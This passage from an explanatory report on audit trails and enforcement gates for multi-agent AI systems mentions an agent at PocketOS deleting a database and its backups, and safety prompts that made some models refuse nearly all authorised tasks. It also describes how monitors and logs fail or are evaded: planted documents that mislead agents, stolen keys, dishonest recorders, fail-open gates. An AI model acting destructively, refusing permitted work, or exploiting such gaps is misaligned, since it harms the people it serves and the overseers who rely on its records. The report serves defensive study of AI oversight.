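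Publishing the latest hash of the chain would expose the same cut. With a Merkle root, the company can also prove one entry's place in the log without disclosing the other entries. For entry 3, it gives the auditor the entry, h4 and h12. The auditor calculates h3, then h34, then the root, and compares the result with the published root. In a log of a million entries, the proof needs only about 20 hashes.

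In the next table, the editor can rewrite the log file but has no signing keys. The last column covers the case where the company published the root at 14:05, before the edit.

| Edit | Hash chain only | Chain with signed entries | Root published before the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change B to A in entry 3 | Exposed, unless the editor recalculates the hash in entry 4 | Exposed | Exposed |
| Remove entry 3 | Exposed, unless the editor recalculates the hash in entry 4 | Exposed | Exposed |
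| Change entry 4 | Not exposed | Exposed | Exposed |
| Cut off entries 3 and 4 | Not exposed | Not exposed | Exposed |
| Delete the table without writing an entry | Not exposed | Not exposed | Not exposed |

Timing matters for the last column. If someone cuts off the log at 14:04, the root published at 14:05 will match the shortened log. Du and Chen publish a root at the end of each fixed period, so a shorter period leaves less time for undetected cuts.

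Nian and colleagues grade the protection of a record on four levels:

- Level 0: there is no protection, and anyone with access can change entries undetected.
- Level 1: the log is append-only, so nobody can delete or reorder entries, but no cryptography ties the entries together.
- Level 2: a hash chain links the entries.
- Level 3: signatures on entries or batches let a third party check the log without relying on the system that produced it.

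A database table that its owner can edit is at level 0, and so is a transcript that the agent's own tools can modify. Only two of the approaches that Nian and colleagues surveyed had any tamper-evident or cryptographic protection. The scale has no level for publication, so a log can reach level 3 and still lose its last entries unnoticed. A company that aims for level 3 should therefore also publish its log's roots.

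### Events that nobody recorded

The last row of the table of edits is a failure of completeness. Hashes, signatures and published roots protect only integrity.

Sardianos, Pla and colleagues (2026), in *HANSARD*, a proposed design for investigating multi-agent systems, start from the assumption that the suspects produce the record. They therefore move the recording out of the agents' reach, to five points that an agent must pass through to do anything:

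- a call to a model
- a call to a tool
- a message to another agent
- a write to memory
- a delegation of work

A recorder sits at each of the five points. It isn't an agent, and nothing in the content it records can give it instructions. It signs and chains its entries with a key kept in isolated hardware, and it publishes roots continuously. The same points could also be used to block actions.

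Each recorder also numbers its entries in sequence, separately for each channel. Suppose three of B's tool calls are numbered 41, 42 and 43, and 42 is the deletion. If someone suppresses entry 42, the gap is visible as soon as 43 arrives. The gap shows that B made a tool call between 41 and 43, which would be enough to discredit a claim that B had been idle, but it doesn't reveal what the call was.

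Numbering messages also helps an investigator interpret a missing record. Records often can't distinguish a step that never happened from one that nobody recorded, which Nian and colleagues treat as an open problem. In the example, the investigator doesn't know whether C approved the deletion. Without numbering, the lack of a recorded approval proves very little. But if C's outgoing messages are numbered without gaps from 14:00 to 14:03 and none is an approval, then C sent no approval through that channel during those minutes.

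Numbering calls to reveal missing entries has two weaknesses. If the last call before a shutdown disappears, no later number reveals the gap, so the recorder would need to publish a final count or write empty entries at regular intervals. The recorder also has to assign each number before anyone can drop the entry. A dishonest recorder could ignore call 42 and give its number to the next call, leaving no gap.

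Completeness also applies only to the channels the recorders cover. Sardianos and colleagues want the company to list the covered channels and the known uncovered ones, and to seal and publish the list before the agents start work. An investigator could then distinguish evidence the company never arranged to collect from evidence that has disappeared. The list would also limit, in advance, how strong a later finding could be. Sardianos and colleagues have not yet built or tested the system.

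### Sorting what survives

After an incident, some entries may be damaged, forged or absent. *Audita* deals with this by making messages refer to each other. Each message contains its author, its content, the hashes of the messages that it acts on, the change that it is meant to bring about, and the author's signature. The system also keeps receipts of delivery. It then sorts the messages into three groups:

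- **Certified:** the signature is valid, the cited messages exist, the receipts are consistent, and the message matches the published root.
- **Suspect:** the message fails at least one of these checks.
- **Missing:** another message cites it, or a receipt for it exists, but the message itself is gone.

Suppose B's deletion command cites P's instruction, and someone later removes that instruction. B's command still contains the instruction's hash, so *Audita* lists the instruction as missing. If the same person inserts a replacement that appears to come from A, the replacement is suspect because it lacks A's signature. *Audita* uses only certified messages as evidence when it calculates each agent's responsibility, and missing messages make the result less certain.

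Du and Chen tested the sorting in a simulated facility with several robots. They applied the same forgeries to a signed record and to a copy of its text without signatures or seals. The forgeries changed no verdicts with the signed record, but they framed an innocent agent in all 450 trials with the unsigned copy. In 450 deletion tests, *Audita* flagged every deletion and reported a wider range for each agent's responsibility, which always contained the true value. The signed record's result follows almost by definition, since the system discards whatever fails verification. The unsigned copy's result is more informative because it shows how easily a forger can mislead a careful analysis of causes when the log is unprotected.

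The citations deserve less trust than the signatures. Du and Chen treat a citation as the citing agent's admission that it acted because of the cited message. But a language model's list of its reasons is a self-report, with the weaknesses described earlier. A citation can also be malicious. In one of Du and Chen's attacks, an agent with a valid key does harm only when an innocent agent's message is present, and cites that message. Across 600 simulated incidents, attacks by such insiders always made the innocent agent a real cause of the outcome. *Audita* never found the innocent agent culpable, because it also requires a breach of that agent's own registered duties. Sardianos and colleagues are more cautious and give an agent's account of its reasoning no causal weight.

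### How much linked records help

*Agent-Canary-Mas* (Liu, Gai and colleagues, October 2026) measured how much links between agents' records improve attribution. The benchmark covers three protocols that agents use to find each other and exchange work: Agent2Agent (A2A), the Agent Network Protocol (ANP) and the Bot Coordination Service (BCS).

The benchmark has 975 pairs of tasks in finance, healthcare, logistics, research and travel. The two versions in each pair differ in one detail, which a legitimate participant controls and manipulates in the harmful version. In one finance task, a coordinator must check whether a batch of payments has been approved. A participant changes its own description so that the coordinator may select it as the source for this. The participant doesn't break into any system, and every message it sends is valid under the protocol.

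For each run in which the manipulation caused harm, Liu and colleagues asked a language model to name the responsible agents, using the same model and prompt with each of two sets of records. One set held the protocol's ordinary records. The other added links showing which participant the system selected, which agent received a message, which agent acted on it and what changed as a result. They scored the answers by F1, which combines the share of named agents that were responsible with the share of responsible agents that the model named, and has a maximum of 100%.

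| Protocol | Ordinary records | Linked records |
|---|---|---|
| A2A | 20.0% | 100.0% |
| ANP | 0.0% | 93.9% |
| BCS | 69.0% | 92.6% |
| Average | 29.7% | 95.5% |

ANP's ordinary records show clearly that an agent authenticated itself and that a call succeeded, but they don't connect a result to the agent that used it, and the model identified nobody correctly. A2A's records describe individual messages and state changes, often several times, but don't link them into a chain. BCS did much better because a central coordinator records who belongs to a session and where messages go.

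Even so, BCS scored only 11.1% on attacks that exploited a participant's identity. Its records showed that an agent was a member of the session, but not how the agent was chosen for its role or whether it was entitled to that role. Adding that information raised the score to 88.9%. For the deleted table, useful records would link P's choice of B to the instruction B received, then to the table name B used, and finally to the deletion.

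The improvement is large enough to justify prioritizing links over more detailed logs. However, the scores probably overstate how well linked records would work in practice, because the researchers planted one dishonest participant in each harmful task and designed the links around the stages its influence would pass through. A real incident may take a route nobody anticipated. The tests also didn't include compromised infrastructure, collusion or credential theft. The comparison used only harmful runs, so it doesn't show how often the model would accuse someone after an accident.

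### Stolen keys, side channels and dishonest recorders

A signature shows which key signed an entry. If A copies B's key from a shared disk, A can delete the table and sign as B, and the entry will pass every check. Du and Chen assume that nobody steals keys. Kühlewind and Birkholz reduce the risk with short-lived credentials and with attestation, which is evidence about what software produced a record and how it was configured at the time. Neither measure helps if a malicious document misleads B into deleting the table, because B's signature would correctly identify B as the executor but would not show that the document caused the deletion.

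Agents can also influence each other without sending a message. In the case of diffuse causation described earlier, recorders could capture A's change to the website and B's deletion, but no message would show the link between them, because A influenced B through the state of the website. Du and Chen measured the effect of such gaps by moving 31% of the coordination off the recorded channel. *Audita* then missed 0.157 of the responsibility, on a scale where each agent's degree runs from 0 to 1. In 1,200 simulated runs, it never assigned the missing part to another agent, which would have been a worse error.

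A dishonest recorder is the hardest of these problems because it can leave out an event or record a false one, then sign, chain and publish the result. Sardianos and colleagues conclude that no design can defeat a dishonest recorder inside one organisation. Records held by another organisation can at least reveal an inconsistency. If the company in the example runs the harness, the database and the log store, a customer who lost data has only the company's word for what the first version of the log contained. An outside database provider that publishes its own roots would improve the customer's position. Kühlewind and Birkholz acknowledge that their architecture fails if a service refuses to record what reached it, or if all the operators collude.

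### Cost and privacy

In tests by Nian and colleagues, checking each action before it ran and writing a tamper-evident record added a median of 8.3 milliseconds. This is negligible next to the seconds a model may take to choose an action, but the figure doesn't cover everything in HANSARD. Sardianos and colleagues leave open whether a busy system could support recorders at all five points. For a small team, separate credentials and a daily published root would be a large improvement for little effort.

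Privacy may be the bigger obstacle, because a record that can settle a dispute contains prompts, customer data and business secrets. The proposals by Sharif and by Kühlewind and Birkholz would both let a company log hashes and keep the content elsewhere under its own controls. Sharif's format also lets a company erase a record's content and leave a marker that preserves the chain.

If the log holds only a hash of B's command and the company has erased the command itself, the investigator can't read which table B named. The investigator can only guess, for example by hashing one version of the command with `customers` and another with `"Customers"`, and comparing the results with the logged hash. An outsider can make the same guesses, so hashing protects short or predictable text poorly. The shared identifiers that link records across agents also let the services involved follow a user's activity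 from one service to another. Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest encrypting these identifiers for the auditor, or using a different one for each service.

### Draft standards and the EU AI Act

Agent audit records have no agreed standard yet. Two proposals are before the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. Both are individual drafts that no IETF working group has adopted. Sharif published the second version of *Agent Audit Trail* on 19 August 2026, and it expires on 19 February 2027. The second version of the architecture by Kühlewind and Birkholz dates from 7 September 2026 and expires on 11 March 2027. An IETF session proposal, *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, sets aside 45 minutes to discuss a charter for a possible group.

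The two drafts would fit together reasonably well. Sharif specifies what a record contains and how to chain it, while Kühlewind and Birkholz specify who should write which records and leave the exact formats for later. Sharif trusts the agent more, letting it produce its own trail. Kühlewind and Birkholz want an independent service to sign and register the records, because an agent that records itself can't give a third party proof. The independent service is clearly better for a dispute between A and B.

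The European Union's AI Act will require some record-keeping for high-risk systems. Under Article 12, as Sharif quotes it, these systems "shall technically allow for the automatic recording of events" over their lifetime. Article 26(6) requires deployers, the organisations that use these systems, to keep the logs they control for at least six months.

Neither duty applies yet. Du and Chen describe the recording obligation as already in force, and the first version of Sharif's draft gives a date of August 2026, but the EU has since postponed it. According to National Law Review, the amending regulation took effect on 27 July 2026. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, gives the current dates:

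- 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as employment, credit assessment and critical infrastructure
- 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in regulated products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices and machinery

Technical standards for high-risk systems are also late. By October 2026 only the one on quality management had appeared, and the rest were still in development.

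The company in the example may never have to comply, because tidying a customer database is not in itself a high-risk use. Even if a company does comply, its logs could fail to distinguish A from B, because events can be recorded automatically even when agents share a credential. Sardianos and colleagues also consider six months short, because intruders can go unnoticed for a long time and lawsuits take longer still. They suggest keeping the published roots for years, which costs little, even if the company deletes the content sooner. A root can still show whether someone else's copy of a deleted log is genuine.

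## Recording an action and preventing it

A recorder receives and stores information about an action, whereas an enforcement point is a component the action passes through, which can block it. One component can do both, but recording and blocking protect against different losses.

If the company had built good records before 14:02, they would show that B deleted the customer table on P's instruction, without C's approval, and nobody could have edited them unnoticed. But the table would still be gone. If the company had instead kept its poor records and set the database to refuse any deletion of that table, the data would be safe, but the database would log the refusal under the credential that A and B share. The company wouldn't know which worker to repair, and the same worker might try again by another route.

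Preventing an action therefore doesn't require identifying the agent that executes it, though repair does. Refusing one command is also much milder than suspending a worker, which requires evidence about who acted.

### What a monitor can enforce by halting a run

In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), the computer scientist Fred Schneider worked out which rules a mechanism can enforce if it can only watch a run and halt it. Treat a run as a sequence of events, σ = e₁e₂e₃…, and let P(σ) mean that the run is acceptable. An enforceable rule must meet three conditions:

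1. Whether a run is acceptable depends on that run alone.
2. Every unacceptable run has a finite beginning that is already unacceptable. If P(σ) is false, then P(e₁…eᵢ) is false for some i.
3. No continuation can make an unacceptable beginning acceptable again.

Computer scientists call such rules safety properties, and the company's approval rule is one. Suppose P instructs B, B prepares the deletion command, and the database carries it out. If C hasn't approved the deletion by then, the run has broken the rule, and a later approval can't undo the violation. A monitor can enforce the rule by halting B just before the deletion.

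The rule "C must eventually answer every request for approval" fails the second condition. However long B has waited, C could still answer, so no finite part of the run shows a violation. If the rule instead requires an answer within ten minutes, a violation can be detected, but a monitor still can't enforce the rule, because halting the agents doesn't make C answer or keep the ten minutes from running out. The conditions are therefore necessary but not sufficient for a monitor to enforce a rule.

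Rules about information often fail the first condition. Suppose A's messages to a supplier must reveal nothing about the customer records. A message reveals something about the records if it would have been different had they been different, so checking the rule requires comparing runs. The usual substitute is a stricter rule about a single run. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) gives the example of barring an agent that has read confidential content from sending anything outside for the rest of the session. A monitor can enforce this if it keeps a record of earlier events, but it will also block harmless messages.

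Causation raises the same difficulty because a monitor observes only the actual run. Whether P's conduct made a difference to the loss of the table depends on what would have happened if P had sent a different name. The monitor can enforce a rule about table names or approvals, which might prevent the loss, but someone still has to work out the causes afterwards.

Schneider's monitor can only halt execution. Tallam's design has more options, including narrowing an agent's permissions, changing the arguments of a call and undoing a completed action. For example, it could let B continue with read-only access. These options make interventions less disruptive, but they don't provide evidence of what would have happened in another run.

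### Gates on tool calls

The usual enforcement point for agents is a gate on tool calls. Before a call runs, the gate sends a description of it to a policy engine, a program that checks the call against the company's rules. The gate then allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a person to review.

Shaw (2026), in *One Policy, Four Interception Points*, tested the same policy at four positions in Oathpost, a system that Shaw built:

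- a wrapper inside the agent's own process
- a hook that a coding agent runs before each tool call
- a gateway in front of a tool server
- a proxy on the network path

In each full run, Shaw made 1,865 comparisons between the wrapper and the other positions, and the decisions and records always matched. But the positions can't all carry the same information. An ordinary web request, for instance, has no field for a chain of delegation, so a proxy can't apply a rule that depends on whether the head of the data team authorised the work.

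Where the gate sits also matters for the deleted table. A gate in the harness can identify the agent instance, but it checks the command before the hops that may change it. In the earlier PowerShell example, that gate would have allowed the correct request to delete the old copy, and the database would still have deleted the live table. A gate at the database checks the command that will run, but it can't identify which worker sent it because the workers share a credential. If each worker had its own credential, the database gate could check both the final command and its sender, so it would be the better place for rules about deletion.

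### A decision rule for the delete command

Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya (2026), in *VeriWeave Govern*, propose a gate whose final decision doesn't depend on a language model. A request has seven parts: the agent, the operation, the resource, the purpose, the context, the evidence and the time. The gate finds every rule that matches the request and decides as follows:

- **Deny** if any matching rule denies the action.
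- Otherwise, **review** if a matching rule calls for review, if required evidence is missing, or if no rule matches.
- Otherwise, **allow**.

A denial always takes precedence, so the order of the rules in the policy file makes no difference. If a rule requires a specific type of evidence, such as an approved change record, no number of other documents can replace it. The gate scores each item of evidence on features such as its source, age and signature, and accepts it only if the score is above a threshold.

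Suppose the company has two rules. Rule 1 allows a worker to delete a table if the request includes C's approval and a catalogue entry marking the table as obsolete. Rule 2 forbids deleting any table that the request's context lists as in use by the website.

| B's request | Matching rules | Evidence | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the old copy | 1 | Both items accepted | Allow |
| Delete the old copy | 1 | C's approval missing | Review |
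| Delete the live table, listed as in use | 1 and 2 | Both items accepted | Deny |
| Delete the live table, no information on use | 1 | Catalogue entry missing | Review |
| Delete the live table, no information on use | 1 | Both items accepted, but both are mistaken | Allow |
| Empty the live table without deleting it | None | None required | Review |

The fourth row may be closest to what happened at 14:02. P gave B the wrong name, so B would have had no catalogue entry marking that table as obsolete. The gate would have held the command for review, and a reviewer might have noticed that it named the live table. Leaving evidence out wouldn't have improved B's chances, since missing evidence never turns a review into an allow.

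The fifth row shows a weakness in Rule 2, which applies only if the context lists the table as in use. If the context omits that fact, the rule no longer denies the deletion, and mistaken evidence then gets it allowed. Shaw describes a similar gap in Oathpost. If a call reaches the policy engine without a destination, rules that restrict destinations count as "not applicable", and the engine allows the call. A company can close the gap in Rule 2 by having the gate look up whether a table is in use instead of relying on the request.

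Mohsenzadegan and colleagues tested the rule on 60,000 synthetic cases. It allowed no case that it should have denied or reviewed, and without the evidence check it would have wrongly allowed 28.7% of them. But the answer key followed the same logic as the gate, so a high score mostly confirms that the software implements the rule.

In a smaller but more informative test, two people independently judged 150 constructed cases based on EU and Austrian law and agreed on all of them. VeriWeave allowed nothing that they would have stopped, but it held for review 30 of the 80 actions they would have allowed. A language model, Gemma 4 31B, also allowed nothing they would have stopped, and it disagreed with them in only four cases. It would have caused much less unnecessary work on this set, but a model's output is harder to predict and reproduce than that of a fixed rule.

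### Why a prompt is not an enforcement point

The company could have told B in its prompt never to delete a table without C's approval. This might prevent some bad deletions, but B's model would still choose the command, and nothing would stop a wrong one from reaching the database. A malicious document or tool result could also cause the model to ignore the instruction. A check in the harness, by contrast, runs on every call it covers, regardless of what the model has read.

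Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Designing for Doubt*, compared the two approaches in 144 simulated tasks in personnel administration and computer operations. In 120 of them, the agent lacked information or permission it needed. The other 24 were matched tasks in which the user had supplied it. Seven models did the tasks with no safety policy, with a policy in the prompt, and with checks that ran before each tool call.

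| Set-up | Hazardous tasks stopped | Authorised tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No safety policy | 50.8–80.0% | 25.0–91.7% |
| Policy in the prompt | 63.3–83.3% | 4.2–83.3% |
| Checks before each call | 87.5–90.8% | 75.0–91.7% |

The safety prompt made some models refuse almost everything. GPT-4o completed 19 of the 24 authorised tasks without a policy, one with the prompt, and 22 with the checks. For three other models, the prompt improved both safety and the completion of authorised work. A company would therefore have to test a safety prompt on its own model to know its effect.

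Twenty-four authorised tasks is a small sample, and some of the models are now old. One of the checks also used a separate language model to decide whether the user had given permission, so it could misread a conversation. The check is an enforcement point because it sits in the path of the call, but it can still make wrong decisions if it is badly designed.

### What tests of blocking show

Nian and colleagues built and tested Aegis, a gate that extracts the text from a tool call's arguments, checks it for signs of risk, applies the company's rules, and then allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a person. In their tests, Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in a curated set before they had any effect, but it also wrongly stopped six of 500 benign calls (1.2%). The median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, and 99% of calls took no more than 23.1 milliseconds. Shaw measured longer median times on a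 laptop, from 39.5 milliseconds for the wrapper to 91.8 for the gateway.

The 48 attacks show that the gate can detect and stop the kinds of attack its developers collected, but not how often it would stop attacks in general. Even if the 48 had been a random sample, a gate that misses 6% of attacks would have about a 5% chance of stopping all of them (0.94⁴⁸ ≈ 0.05). The set was curated, though, and a real attacker can study the gate and try something else.

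The deletion at 14:02 also differed from these attacks. B had permission to delete tables, the command was well formed, and nobody was trying to do harm, but the command named the wrong table. To stop it, a gate has to check which tables are in use, and a scan for suspicious text doesn't do that.

The 1.2% false-positive rate was measured on 500 benign calls, which included database queries, file reads and text processing. A gate may stop legitimate deletions more often, because they look more like harmful ones. Even at 1.2%, most alarms can be false when harmful calls are rare. If one call in 10,000 is harmful (an invented figure), a gate that catches every harmful call will also stop about 120 harmless ones in every 10,000 calls.

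A company can usually catch more attacks by accepting more false alarms. *Parallax* (2026) tested a gate on 280 attacks and 50 legitimate calls. The default setting blocked 277 attacks and no legitimate calls. The strictest setting blocked all 280 attacks, but also 36% of the legitimate calls. One of the three attacks that got through the default setting deleted a temporary file, which the gate's evaluator had rated low-risk.

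### Why a logged "deny" does not prove that the action was stopped

A policy engine logs its decisions, but another component has to carry them out. Suppose the engine logged "deny" for B's command at 14:02, yet the table is gone. The log may still be accurate, because several things can happen between a decision and its effect.

The simplest explanation is that the gate was only observing. Companies often run a new policy without blocking anything at first, to find bad rules before they interrupt work, and Mohsenzadegan and colleagues recommend this. In Oathpost's observe mode, the policy engine records its decision, but the action always proceeds. Shaw therefore separates the *decision* from the *effective decision*, which records what the system did with the call. For B's command, the two fields would contain "deny" and "allow". An investigator who had only the first would wrongly conclude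 that someone else deleted the table.

A bug can also make a gate forward a call after receiving a denial. Shaw introduced this fault deliberately, and the test suite caught it in all 170 cases where it could make a difference. The suite used a stand-in for the protected tool to record whether the call had arrived, rather than relying on the gate's own record.

Tallam's architecture addresses the problem by collecting reports from the components that carry out a decision. A central policy engine decides once and sends directives to four parts of the company's infrastructure: the network, the identity system, the machines that run the software, and the data systems. Each part returns a signed report on whether it carried out its directive fully, partly or not at all. The evidence record combines these reports with the original decision.

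For B's command, the engine might instruct the identity system to withdraw B's permission to delete and the database to refuse the command. If the database reports that it refused the command but the identity system reports that it failed to withdraw the permission, the table is safe for now, but B can still try to delete others. If no report arrives from the database, the investigator knows only that the engine ordered a refusal. Tallam requires the record to distinguish a missing report from a report that nothing happened.

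These reports are better evidence than the decision alone, but a faulty component could still report refusing an action that it let through. Tallam has implemented the policy engine but has not yet tested the complete system. In the example, the company should also check that the table still exists and that the database log contains no deletion.

Some gates could not have stopped the action. Wang (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Agent Actions*, requires each record to include this limit. The design rates how much control each of six ways of connecting a governance system to an agent provides, from strong for code built into the agent's software to weak for an observer that receives results afterwards. It also classifies every approval. "Pre-execution gate" means the system could have paused the action before it had any effect, while "observe only" means the evidence arrived too late for that. If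 C's approval was "observe only", withholding it couldn't have stopped B.

Wang also gives blocked actions a record of their own, a "non-execution proof", so that they don't just appear as gaps in the log. The word "proof" is somewhat strong, because the record still depends on what the agent's software reported. To show how much it reported, Wang calculates

receipt completeness = expected reports that arrived ÷ reports expected.

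The reports can cover four stages: before the model receives its input, before the tool runs, after it runs, and before the agent gives its output. If the company expects all four for B's command and gets only the first two, completeness is 0.5. The missing third report would show whether the deletion ran. In Wang's test of 96 action records, completeness was 0.516. Wang deliberately included systems that permit only observation, so this isn't an estimate for agents in general, but it shows how much evidence can be missing even with a governance system in place.

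Even a successful denial blocks only one call. B could have sent the deletion again through a script, or A could have sent it a minute later. To show that nobody deleted the table, the company needs evidence from every route through which it could have been deleted.

### Failing open or failing closed

Sometimes a gate can't get a decision, for example because the policy engine is down. If the gate fails closed, it refuses the call. If it fails open, it lets the call through, ideally with an alert. Tallam's architecture fails closed by default. Oathpost fails open with an alert by default, even for agents whose policy is supposed to block forbidden actions.

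Shaw found a defect that made the coding-agent hook stop before consulting the policy engine when a tool call contained certain unusual values. If the session failed closed, the hook refused the call but left no record of a decision. If it failed open, the hook returned no verdict and added one to a counter of missing evidence, and the coding agent's own permission settings determined whether the call ran. Only five of the 1,360 generated test cases triggered the defect, but an agent could trigger it by choosing such a value.

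If this had happened to B's deletion, failing closed would have saved the table, but nobody could have explained the refusal. Failing open might have lost the table, and the counter wouldn't have included the command or the policy's decision on it.

The better choice depends on the action. Let p be the probability that a call is harmful when the gate has failed, H the cost of letting a harmful call through, and D the cost of delaying a legitimate one. Failing closed has the lower expected cost if

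p × H > (1 − p) × D, or equivalently p > D ÷ (D + H).

Suppose a delay costs $50, losing the customer table costs $500,000, and wrongly reading a table costs $1,000 (all invented). For deletions, the threshold is 50 ÷ 500,050, so the gate should fail closed if more than about one deletion in 10,000 is harmful. For reads, the threshold is 50 ÷ 1,050, or one in 21. A company could reasonably have the gate fail closed for deletions and open for most reads.

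But the value of p shouldn't come from ordinary traffic. If an agent or an attacker can make the gate fail, harmful calls will be more common during failures than at other times. Shaw's defect allowed this, which is a strong reason to fail closed for any action the company can't undo.

Whether a gate fails open or closed also determines what happens when the policy engine has a bug. Oathpost checks each request with two separate implementations of its rules and gives no decision if they disagree about which rules a request breaks. Shaw made small changes to the engines' code, and 66% of the changed versions that ran produced such a disagreement in at least one test case. When this happens, a gate that fails closed refuses the call, while one that fails open may let it through.

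### Prevention first or accountability first

Some losses are permanent, which is the strongest reason to put prevention first. The agent at PocketOS deleted a database and its backups with a single call, so nobody reading a log could have intervened in time. According to Tallam, the last chance to stop an action without having to repair its effects comes just before the call leaves the agent system. A record made later can help the company explain the loss to its customers but can't restore their data.

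But gates also interrupt legitimate work. *Aegis OS* (2026), a project unrelated to the Aegis gate, examined 28,087 tool calls from 52 real sessions. Asking a person about every call that changed something would have interrupted 53.3% of all calls. Checking changes only when the agent was about to commit them reduced this to 5.0%, and the full design reduced it to 1.1%. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues warn that too many reviews may lead teams to bypass the gate or approve requests mechanically. With mechanical approval, the records would show human approval for actions that nobody had really considered.

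Nian and colleagues answer the claim that blocking matters more than auditing by arguing that every outcome of a gate needs a record. A blocked action needs an explanation, an allowed action needs a trace, and when a person overrides the gate, someone may later need to know who did so and why. They also argue that enforcement improves the evidence, because a gate is present when the action occurs and can record the request and the decision together. This second argument is convincing for identifying the executor, provided that the gate can distinguish between agent instances. It is less convincing for the rest of the delegation chain, since Aegis records the immediate executor and its session but not everyone who delegated the work.

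Many agent systems do little to record or prevent actions. According to *Architectural Design Decisions in AI Agent Harnesses* (2026), 40% of the projects surveyed kept no record of security events, and 17% ran commands on the host machine without isolation.

For the company in the example, deletion is the action most clearly worth preventing. It is rare, hard to undo and easy to recognise, so even a high rate of false alarms would disrupt little work. Keeping deleted tables for a day before erasing them would also help, because the company could restore them during that time. For routine reads and edits, which are frequent and mostly reversible, good records and occasional checks are probably enough.

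Gates can't cover everything, because someone has to think of each rule in advance. In the earlier case of diffuse causation, every agent followed its instructions, so a gate with the same rules would have allowed every step. A rule covering the past day instead of the past hour would have protected the live table, but the company would have had little reason to write it until its records showed why the table had looked idle.

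## Reconciling observations that conflict

If no gate stopped the deletion, the investigator has to work from the records. The harness log lists A, the monitor names B, A denies deleting anything, and the database log shows only the shared credential. At least one of these observations must be wrong. A procedure for dealing with the conflict has four steps:

1. Align the events, so that entries about the same action can be compared.
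2. Trace each observation to its origin.
3. List every history that fits the verified facts.
4. Weigh the histories.

An investigator who starts by weighing may compare entries about two different commands, or count one piece of evidence twice.

### Aligning the events and tracing the observations

Aligning the logs starts with their timestamps. As Breitinger, Studiawan and Hargreaves (2025) explain in *Timeline Based Event Reconstruction for Digital Forensics*, systems store times in different formats, at different resolutions, and in either local time or UTC, the international reference time. Suppose the harness log uses local time to the minute, the database log uses UTC to the millisecond, and local time is an hour ahead. The deletion then appears at 14:02 in one log and at 13:02:07.316 in the other. An investigator who overlooks the difference will search the wrong hour of the database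 log and may match A's request to a harmless command. Even after conversion, the harness times don't show the order of events within the same minute, so the investigator needs other details to link the entries, such as a session number or the command text.

It is best to copy every log before trying to reconcile conflicting observations. Breitinger and colleagues point out that later, unrelated activity can alter or overwrite the traces of an event.

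Tracing means finding out what each observation was based on. *Cooperative Monitoring to Diagnose Multiagent Plans* (Micalizio and Torasso, 2014) studies teams of agents that carry out a shared plan while each sees only part of its surroundings. The agents exchange direct observations instead of beliefs. A belief is one agent's interpretation, so passing on a mistaken one spreads the mistake.

The monitor's label is a belief in this sense. If it rests on a message in which B told P that A had deleted the table, the investigator should use the message instead of the label. The evidence against B is then B's accusation against A. B may have read the harness log, in which case the message adds no evidence beyond the log.

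Signed observations need tracing too, because a signature doesn't make a claim true. Messages in *PCM* (2026), a protocol for communication between agents, therefore carry evidence recorded by a party other than the agent.

For the rest of the calculation, suppose that the monitor judged the agents' activity independently and that the database log is complete and unaltered.

### Listing the histories that fit the facts

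James, Gladyshev and colleagues (2013), in *Analysis of Evidence using Formal Event Reconstruction*, demonstrate this step with a dispute about an office printer. Alice claims that she never uses it and shouldn't have to pay for supplies. Bob claims that they both use it. The printer stores jobs in a directory and follows fixed rules:

- A new job goes into the first free entry.
- Each user can have only one job waiting at a time.
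- After printing, the entry becomes free but keeps the owner's name until another job overwrites it.

The administrator finds Bob's name in the first two entries and nothing in the others. If Bob had been the only one to print, the first entry would have been free each time, and all his jobs would have gone into it. Alice, the only other user, must have had a job in the first entry when Bob's went into the second, and a later job of Bob's must have overwritten her name.

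James and colleagues reach this result by modelling the printer as a state machine, which lists every state of the directory and every event that leads from one state to another. They keep only the paths that begin with an empty directory and end with what the administrator found. A statement is possible if it is consistent with at least one of these paths. Alice's denial is consistent with none of them. Bob's statement is consistent with all of them, but that is weak support because his statement rules nothing out.

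They conclude that Alice must be lying, but the model shows only that someone printed under Alice's name. If Bob had known her password, the directory could look exactly the same. The credential that A and B share presents the same difficulty.

The number of states grows so quickly that modelling even simple real systems in full is difficult. An investigator can keep the list short by separating only those histories that give different answers to the question. For the deleted table, the question is who sent the command:

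| History | Harness log: A | Monitor: B | A's denial |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sent the command | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| B sent the command | Wrong | Right | Right |
| An outsider used the credential | Wrong | Wrong | Right |

The log and the monitor could also both be right, if both workers sent a deletion command. The database log rules this out if it contains only one such command.

Sometimes the surviving records fit two histories equally well. *Beyond Corrected Memory* (2026), which covers whether agents fulfilled their duties, therefore allows the verdict "undetermined" alongside "violation" and "no violation". It also shows when the retained records can't distinguish a run that complied from one that didn't. In the example, the database log alone can't distinguish between any of the three histories.

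### Diagnosis as a set of assumed faults

Consistency-based diagnosis makes this list more precise. In work on multi-agent plans, a diagnosis is a set of actions that, if assumed to have failed, makes the plan consistent with what the agents observed. There may be several such diagnoses.

Micalizio and Torasso work through a plan with eight actions, a1 to a8, in which a8 failed, a4 succeeded and the outcomes of the rest are unknown. They distinguish primary failures from secondary failures, which happen because an earlier action failed. The possible sets of primary failures are {a1}, {a2}, {a8}, {a6, a7} and {a3, a6, a7}. The last is not minimal, because a6 and a7 are enough without a3. Preferring the fewest primary failures still leaves three rival diagnoses, {a1}, {a2} and {a8}. The investigator might discount {a8}, which requires an unknown and very unlikely event.

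Micalizio and Torasso assume that observations may be incomplete but are never wrong. That assumption fails when records conflict, but the method still works if sources take the place of actions. A set of sources is then a diagnosis if the reports of all the *other* sources can be true together, given the verified facts. The deleted table has three diagnoses:

- {harness log}, which means that B sent the command
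- {monitor, A's report}, which means that A sent it
- {harness log, monitor}, which means that an outsider sent it

The outsider diagnosis isn't minimal, because it contains {harness log}. Preferring the fewest faults would select B, since only one source has to be wrong.

This is a poor reason to name B, because it treats every source as equally likely to fail. Counting can also mislead when one error causes another. Micalizio and Torasso count only primary failures for this reason, and an investigator should likewise count a log error and a monitor's repetition of it as one fault. The list of diagnoses helps ensure that no explanation is overlooked, but choosing between them requires some estimate of how reliable each source is.

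### Weighing the histories by Bayes' rule

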